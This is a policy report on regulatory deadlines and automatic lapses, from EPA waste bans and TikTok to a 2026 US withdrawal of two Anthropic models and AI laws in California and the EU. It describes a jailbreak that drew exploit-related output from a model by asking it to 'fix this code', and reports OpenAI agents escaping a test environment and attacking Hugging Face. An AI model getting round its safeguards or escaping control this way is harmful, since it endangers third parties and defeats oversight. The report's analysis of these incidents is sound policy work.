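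Lipton finds this effect in two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Act contained strict mortgage standards that would take effect automatically if a new consumer agency issued no rules within 18 months. Lenders sent the agency large amounts of data, obtained special fee limits for small loans and never sued. Congress also asked the Federal Reserve to set a "reasonable and proportional" limit on the fees that shops pay on debit-card purchases, but included no automatic default. The Federal Reserve first proposed 12 cents per transaction, then set the limit at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase. A court struck the rule down in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

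Lipton suggests that the Federal Reserve may have raised the limit because it feared a suit from the banks, which had nothing to lose by suing. But the suits Lipton describes came from merchants who wanted a lower limit. A strict default could have given them more reason to sue, since winning would have restored the lower limit. A hammer therefore discourages lawsuits only from those the default would hurt.

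### How many of the dates EPA met

EPA issued its first rules on time or nearly so. According to a federal table reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the rule for solvents and dioxins is dated 7 November 1986, one day before the ban would have begun. The second rule appeared on 8 July 1987, the day of its deadline, and the third on 17 August 1988, nine days after its deadline. EPA announced that it had completed the restrictions on 8 May 1990, the final deadline, according to the list of press releases on EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* page.

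EPA's record was slightly worse than these dates suggest, because it left some wastes out of the 1988 and 1989 rules and didn't finish the rules for them until 1990. For those wastes, the law had a milder interim consequence, which let a company keep using a landfill that met modern technical requirements if it certified that it had no practical alternative. The full ban would have followed in May 1990.

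Some of the programme's other deadlines carried no automatic ban. EPA had six months to set a treatment standard for any waste it listed after 1984. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the agency missed these deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA agreed to a new schedule in a consent decree, then issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. EPA was years late on these standards, but it had been nearly on time when lateness would have triggered a ban. Some of the difference may come from the time allowed, since EPA had two years for the first group and only six months for each new waste.

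The deadlines strained EPA's resources. In 1985 *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources* described an agency struggling to change how the country disposed of most of its 250 million tonnes of hazardous waste a year. An internal EPA study around 1990 concluded that the law set too many "high priorities", which conflicted with one another. The Hoover article criticises the resulting rules for their cost, their poor priorities and the incentive they gave companies to dump waste illegally. Some of the cost may have been temporary, because incineration prices fell back somewhat once companies had built more incinerators.

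*Deadlines in Administrative Law* found that federal deadlines in general speed agencies up only modestly. Agencies working to a deadline also more often let rules take effect before the public had commented on them.

Companies and environmental groups both challenged EPA's last set of waste rules in court, despite the hammer. The judges ruled that when a waste was on the list only because of a property such as corrosiveness, companies also had to deal with other hazardous substances it might contain. EPA then had to reconsider its standards. The agency might have made the same mistake with more time, because the dispute was partly about what the law required.

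An AI law could use a hammer where an agency has to write the testing standard. If developers couldn't release new models until the standard existed, they would want the agency to finish it. But they would also want an easy standard, and an agency in a hurry might write one.

### Pesticide approvals that outlast their expiry dates

The European Union approves the active substance in a pesticide, the ingredient that kills the pest or fungus, for a fixed period. EU law requires a new safety review every 10 to 15 years, according to *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*, published by the campaign group PAN Europe. The manufacturer has to apply for renewal, and on paper the approval expires automatically if it is not renewed.

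Article 17 of the pesticide regulation softens the expiry date. If a review is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, the European Commission extends the approval for long enough to finish the review. Like the rule on pending renewals of drug authorisations, this protects a diligent company from slow officials. The Commission has to formally adopt each extension, but one regulation can cover many substances at once, and Article 17 sets no maximum number of extensions.

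In November 2021 the Commission extended its approval of dimoxystrobin, a fungicide, for the sixth time, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) calls it the seventh extension. The group puts the total extension at six years, though it also says that the eventual refusal came ten years too late. In 2023 the Commission decided not to renew the approval, after farmers had been free to use the fungicide for years past its original expiry date.

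Similarly, the weedkiller glyphosate received its fourth extension in December 2022, and the fungicide boscalid had received five, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*. A long review doesn't prove that a substance is dangerous, but the manufacturer keeps selling it until the review ends, while the people and wildlife exposed to it bear any risk the review would have found.

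On 19 November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled on all three substances. In *PAN Europe v Commission* (2025), the dimoxystrobin case, it emphasised that extensions are by nature temporary and exceptional, so the Commission can't grant them systematically and automatically whenever a review is late. The boscalid and glyphosate cases, *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) and *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), depended on whether the delay was beyond the applicant's control. Without that condition, a company could submit an incomplete file and benefit from the time officials needed to repair it.

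Environmental organisations could bring these cases because EU law lets them ask the Commission to review its decision and then go to court if it refuses. The remedy was slow, though. The ruling on dimoxystrobin came four years after the extension and two years after the substance lost its approval. The court decided the case anyway, to prevent the same thing happening again. PAN Europe, which brought the case, says the Commission has kept proposing extensions since the ruling.

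### A ban that took effect for a few hours

Congress passed the American law on TikTok in April 2024 because it feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law gave TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to reduce its stake in the American business to less than 20 percent. If ByteDance missed the deadline, American companies could no longer distribute or host the app. The president was allowed, but not required, to extend the deadline once by 90 days, and only if a sale was already in progress.

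The fines applied to companies such as Apple and Google, which run app stores, and Oracle, which hosted TikTok's service. Each could owe up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

TikTok and ByteDance argued that the law violated freedom of speech. An appeals court rejected their case in December 2024, and on 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), unanimously upheld the law. The Biden administration then said it would not enforce the ban, as Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) reports. Biden's term ended one day after the deadline.

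The ban nevertheless worked at first, without any official fining anyone. *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how Apple and Google suspended the app from their stores, and the hosts Oracle and Akamai stopped serving it. That evening the two hosts put it back online, reportedly because Donald Trump's team had assured them that they would face no liability. Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to restore the app, after the department had apparently sent them written assurances.

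Four more postponements followed. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* lists the five postponements as 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. They add up to 450 days, but the last began before the previous one had ended, so the actual delay was about a year. That is roughly four times the longest extension the law allows, and in January 2025 TikTok did not meet the condition for it.

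### Why app stores and hosts relied on a promise

In April 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, wrote to the companies again. She told each one that it had "committed no violation" and could continue to serve TikTok without legal liability. She also told Apple and Google that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period, but her letters to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft contained no such waiver. The Department of Justice later released the letters.

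Bondi argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the law should not be read to limit those duties. Rozenshtein (2025) replies in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce, and that a law that allows one narrow extension can't plausibly also allow an unlimited one. Rozenshtein also doubts that Bondi's promises would bind a later administration.

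The companies had practical reasons to accept this risk. The promise came from the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law. Once a company had served TikTok for a few weeks, it faced an enormous potential fine, and stopping would not have removed it. Refusing could also have angered a president with many other ways to hurt the company. Rozenshtein points out that Trump could use the unpaid fines to threaten some of the largest American companies.

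The size of the fines may have made them less believable, since no government would expect to collect $850 billion from a host like Akamai. A smaller fine that somebody was certain to collect might have kept TikTok offline for longer.

### Could anyone force the government to act?

Almost two weeks after Trump's first order, nobody had sued to stop it. To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Jacob Huebert, a lawyer, told The Washington Times (2025) that only the government suffered a legal injury from TikTok's continued operation. Rivals that lost users and advertisers to TikTok had a better claim to standing. But Axios' *Why TikTok rivals aren't challenging Trump's executive order* (2025) reports that for companies such as Meta and Snap, the risks of suing outweighed the possible reward.

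A plaintiff with standing would have faced another obstacle, because courts generally leave it to the executive to decide whom to prosecute. The Supreme Court has recently repeated that private parties can't insist that someone else be prosecuted. Congress can create a right to sue, but Rozenshtein finds nothing in the TikTok law that lets private parties force the attorney general to act.

Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta sued in March 2026. They argued that the TikTok extensions had been illegal, that the eventual sale did not comply with the law, and that the attorney general had a duty to investigate. A former ByteDance employee joined them in April, saying that he had lost his job because of the deal and that it had reduced the value of his stock. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government replied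 that shareholders can't sue over an injury to their company and that the plaintiffs had missed a 90-day limit that started with the last extension, in September 2025. The plaintiffs counted the 90 days from January 2026, when Trump approved the deal.

In July the appeals court passed the government's request for dismissal to the judges who will hear the whole case. They had not ruled on it by mid-November, almost two years after the ban should have taken effect. Even if the plaintiffs win, it might be too late to make much difference to users.

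### The sale that followed

On 22 January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX together hold 45 percent. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) notes that this was one day before Trump's last postponement ran out. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the limit, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*.

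The law was therefore arguably a partial success. Bloomberg's *What the TikTok Deal Means for the App's Future in US* (2026) describes the sale as designed to comply with it, and *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) treats the joint venture as the resolution of the dispute. ByteDance had fought the law up to the Supreme Court and probably would not have given up majority ownership without it. In February 2025, Rozenshtein thought a sale highly unlikely because ByteDance had no reason to negotiate if Trump would never enforce the ban. But each order postponed enforcement for only a few months, and the fines remained in the law, so the threat seems to have survived in a weaker form.

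The drawback of that flexibility was that the president could choose when to apply the threat and what would satisfy it. Trump designated the deal a "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale the law requires. The broadcaster KION reports that a company controlled by ByteDance still manages e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American app. The plaintiffs in the shareholder case say that ByteDance also still owns the recommendation algorithm, which was central to the fear of Chinese influence. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) says Trump effectively gave a controlling stake to his friends. The change of ownership came a year late, and it is still disputed whether it achieved the separation from ByteDance that Congress had voted for.

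### Who loses when officials do nothing

All three laws named a date, but official inaction hurt different people in each case.

| Law | Who lost if officials were late or did nothing | Who could postpone the consequence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Companies that needed landfills | EPA, within limits in the law | EPA completed the rules by the final date |
| Pesticides | People and wildlife exposed to the substance | The Commission, repeatedly | Approvals continued for years |
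| TikTok | The public, if the security risk was real, and rival companies | The president, by declining to enforce | The app stayed, and a sale followed after a year |

Under the waste law, the companies best able to press EPA to finish also had the strongest incentive to do so. In the pesticide and TikTok cases, the people harmed by delay were too scattered to exert much pressure or had trouble getting into court, while the manufacturers and the companies serving TikTok could continue as before.

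The power to postpone mattered as much. EPA could delay a waste ban only for reasons that Congress had listed, and citizens could sue over violations, so an official's letter promising not to enforce the ban would have given a landfill little protection. The TikTok law limited extensions even more strictly, but its deadline didn't hold because the only official who could enforce it answered to a president who didn't want it enforced. A legislature can also change a deadline, as the EU did for some duties in its AI Act.

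A popular AI model would resemble TikTok more than a hazardous waste landfill, and the cloud companies hosting it would seek the government's assurance that they wouldn't be penalized. Limiting extensions would do little if one official could still promise not to enforce the ban. Letting others sue would help, but the law would have to define who is injured by a missing evaluation, and American courts might still refuse to hear their cases.

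## The 19-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to force a frontier model off the market three days after its launch. The order was not a penalty for missed testing, since Anthropic had no overdue evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test the safeguards before launch. The withdrawal was not self-executing either, because an official had to decide on it. It is still the closest there has been to a real test of removing a frontier model already on sale, because Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide within hours and the public could not use Fable again for 19 days.

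### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

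Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a national security threat.

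At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the two models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 that night.

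| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Selected Glasswing partners | Available |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Available |
| 26 June | Off for everyone | Cleared for a list of US organisations | Available |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Available |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Available to approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Available |

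### Why an order about foreigners cut everyone off

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not require a general shutdown. Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

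Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools or automated agents could pass a foreign employee's request to Fable, even if the employee never logged in to an Anthropic product. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed nationality checks in its customers' systems as well as its own.

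Officials had asked for a total shutdown earlier in the day without success, and the administration then got one through a licence rule.

The rule's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

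Anthropic also objected, but it complied first. The administration clearly wanted the models offline and had sent a letter threatening prosecution, and Anthropic had no promise of immunity like the one TikTok's hosts received.

### What brought the models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable stayed in place although it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could buy it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

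Anthropic responded to the jailbreak with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic reports that in over 99 percent of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, and that it sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging work than before.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That praise apparently covered the original safeguards too, so it can't fully explain why the government changed its mind. If the original safeguards were already that strong, the measurable difference between 12 June and 30 June was a better block against a single technique.

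Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these commitments, which appear in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own announcement, Anthropic added that government testers would get earlier access to its most capable future models, with staff and computing power to help them.

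These terms went well beyond repairing the flaw. Tom's Hardware reports that on 13 June David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before the order. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, when Lutnick announced that he was withdrawing the controls, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-law term for the risk of technology reaching a forbidden user. He gave no threshold that another developer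 could aim for.

### Who lost service and what it cost

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers' automated work stopped partway through tasks and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Several paid subscription plans were supposed to include Fable at no extra cost until 22 June, so their subscribers lost the last ten days of the offer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, Anthropic included it in paid plans again until 12 July.

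The withdrawal also affected the US government and its allies. Defense One (2026) cites an official's account that the National Security Agency's red teams, which test defences by attacking them, lost access to Mythos. The European Union had received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the order took it away within days. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

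Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, its best general model until 9 June. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some organisations also kept Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had shared with about 200 participants in Glasswing. The industrial security company Dragos confirmed to reporters that it was one of these organisations.

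Anthropic's financial loss is hard to estimate. The prospectus for its public share offering lists the episode among its business risks and warns of serious harm to its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no figure for lost sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $185 million a day, each 1 percent of revenue lost over 19 days would come to about $35 million. The share lost was probably small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, many subscribers were not yet paying extra for it, and customers who moved to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

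FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated the longer-term effect while the models were still offline. Its forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its bad scenarios became worse. The estimated chance of Anthropic listing its shares by late May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 percent. The low end of the range for its market value after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the order ended. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that investors had more to fear from a long or repeated shutdown than from 19 days of lost sales. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026.

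### Security, proportion and politics

The government presented the order as a security measure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said the law did not require one. According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. The security worry was reasonable. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what attackers could do with it, and Fable was the same model with safeguards added. If someone had found a way past those safeguards, any customer might have been able to use Mythos's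 full capabilities.

The Amazon jailbreak did not go nearly that far. Anthropic says it exposed some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problem to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside specialists said similar things. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said Fable had refused to review some code for security issues but had produced patches when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the patches into test scripts by hand, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this a normal ability of any model that writes secure code. One of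 them, Chris Wysopal, said the usual response would be to tell the company and let it patch the flaw.

Others suspected political pressure. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out.

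But the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe that request as part of the same concern about powerful models. This makes pure retaliation unlikely, though hostility may still have made officials quicker to issue an order and less patient with Anthropic's objections. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness about security. On the public evidence, the concern about the model was genuine, but the response was out of proportion to this flaw. A law with a stated trigger would have left less room for suspicion of retaliation, because officials would not have chosen the company or the timing.

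### What carries over to an automatic lapse

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Customers reach Fable through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so Anthropic could switch it off in an evening. A lapse that applied only to some users would be harder to carry out, unless the developer could already identify them.

Anthropic's customers had no warning of the withdrawal. A lapse date would be public from the day of release, so customers could test a substitute in advance and avoid interruptions to their work, though they would still lose the better model. Older models could reduce that loss only if the lapse did not apply to them. Exempting them would be harder to justify if the missing evaluation concerned a danger they share, as they shared the ability described in Amazon's report.

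Once the order was in force, the models stayed off by default, as they would have after a lapse, so Anthropic was the side that needed a quick decision. Translarna's maker, by contrast, had gained from every delay. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person, and within 18 days the company had built and tested a fix for a flaw it considered minor.

A deferred evaluation may take longer than this repair did, because Amazon had already found the defect and Anthropic could train a classifier against it. A developer that still has to run a six-month trial can't finish as quickly, and the trial may uncover something that no classifier can fix. A developer under pressure to resume sales also has an incentive to make the narrowest repair that officials will accept, even if it makes the model less useful to honest customers.

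The June order was politically easy. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days, and the officials who could restore it were the ones who had wanted it withdrawn. Letting a model lapse after a year on sale, under a government that would rather keep it, would be harder and much more like banning TikTok.

None of this would work for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, are public. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, is a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its developer could stop hosting it and take down the files, but people who already had copies could keep using them.

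## Missed obligations under AI laws in California and the European Union

The order against Fable relied on export rules written for other purposes. California and the European Union have laws written specifically for frontier models. These laws require developers to publish safety plans, assess new models and report accidents. Under both, a developer that misses an obligation can keep selling its model until the authorities act. California's law is enforced by the attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws. The EU's is enforced by the European Commission, which has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

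### A safety plan that the developer writes for itself

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risks". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

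According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers must also publish a transparency report on a model's capabilities and risks, regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their internal risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The legislature set those time limits, but developers choose the commitments and deadlines in their own frameworks.

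California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The fine applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, certain false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. An earlier version of the bill capped the fine at $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fine for a missing evaluation. Whistleblowers can sue an employer that violates their rights, but they can't collect that fine. So if the attorney general does nothing, the developer owes no fine and its model stays on sale.

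*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the logic of the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 is weaker on checking compliance. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law has no independent verification, and that California receives summaries of the risks from models used inside a company without the underlying test data. An attorney general who suspected a breach would have to start with what the company had published or subpoena more.

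### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy, called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place before release.

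OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy. It also admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The September complaint was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. Under the framework, OpenAI is to assess every new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It is to give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tier in any category for its next three major releases: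 GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the later models under the Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices met legal requirements. On this view, the tiers restated work OpenAI had already done.

This defence is reasonable for cyber offence, because OpenAI had published a cyber rating for Astra, though under a different name. The rating was "critical", the highest level on its older scale. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI's reports had no equivalent rating and, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. The risk was not obscure, since OpenAI had disclosed about six weeks before Astra's release that its own agents had escaped from a test environment.

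OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about publication. SB 53 penalises both a breach of the framework and a missing or inadequate transparency report, so the attorney general could investigate either. The maximum fine could be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does. The penalty clause has no rule for counting violations. Either fine would be trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

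### A promise without a due date

Forlini's account of the framework mentions no deadline for OpenAI to assign a tier. Without a deadline, outsiders can see that a tier is missing but can't show that it is late. OpenAI could say the assessment was still in progress, and the dispute would then be about how long an assessment should take.

If the framework had committed OpenAI to all four tiers within 30 days of release, Astra's would have been due in early October, and anyone could have checked the company's website the next day to see whether it had met the deadline. OpenAI could still have argued about the quality of its assessment, but not about whether the deadline had passed.

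The one date SB 53 sets is for the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the risk assessments made under the developer's framework. That helps the Midas Project, because a complete report on Astra should have covered all four categories. But OpenAI could reply that it only has to summarise assessments it has already carried out. Courts often read a "reasonable time" into contracts that give no date, and a California judge might do the same with a safety framework if the attorney general brought a case.

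The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that promises to test "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises a test by 1 June. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Developers can also change their rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a duty to publish any material change within 30 days, so a company that no longer wanted to assign tiers could openly remove them from its framework.

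SB 53 is therefore a poor basis for deferred evaluations unless the legislature requires dates in the framework and bars developers from moving them after release. Developers could still decide which tests suit their models, so requiring dates would avoid the danger the American Enterprise Institute sees in prescriptive rules, which is that they freeze technical content.

### What the attorney general did

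The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over a different matter. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The gap presumably arose because legislators had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, such as death or injury.

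California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) gives the two legal grounds as public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

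*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in its caption, but not SB 53. Yet its accusation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" closely resembles a breach of SB 53. California's unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the Attorney General may be able to use SB 53 indirectly. Under the older laws, a court can also order a stop to dangerous testing, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for.

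OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint disputes that OpenAI cooperated. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, although it had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even a determined attorney general can struggle to find out what a developer has done.

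There is no public sign that Bonta has sought a fine over the missing tiers. That may be a sensible use of his staff, since a real cyberattack matters more than a missing rating. But an office that chooses its cases this way will usually not pursue missed evaluations until something has gone wrong, and those evaluations are supposed to find the danger before then. The tiers might not have helped much in this case, because the attack came from experimental models, not the ones on sale.

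### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model of requiring a published framework, transparency reports and incident reports. Both set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York requires large developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies to monitor. Illinois requires independent third-party auditors to check whether developers did what they promised, but the state does not license the auditors, and a critical audit has no automatic effect on the model. In New York the attorney general has to go to court to fine a developer, and the same is presumably true in Illinois. A federal law could override all three states' rules.

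### What the Commission can do to a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

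The Commission's powers are much stronger than those of an American attorney general. Under Article 101 of the Act it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't need a court's permission for either, although the developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

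The Commission must still decide to use each power. If a developer's risk assessment is missing, the Commission's AI Office can ask for documents. If the answer is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may then open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments instead of accepting an order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. An independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but neither can compel the Commission to punish anyone.

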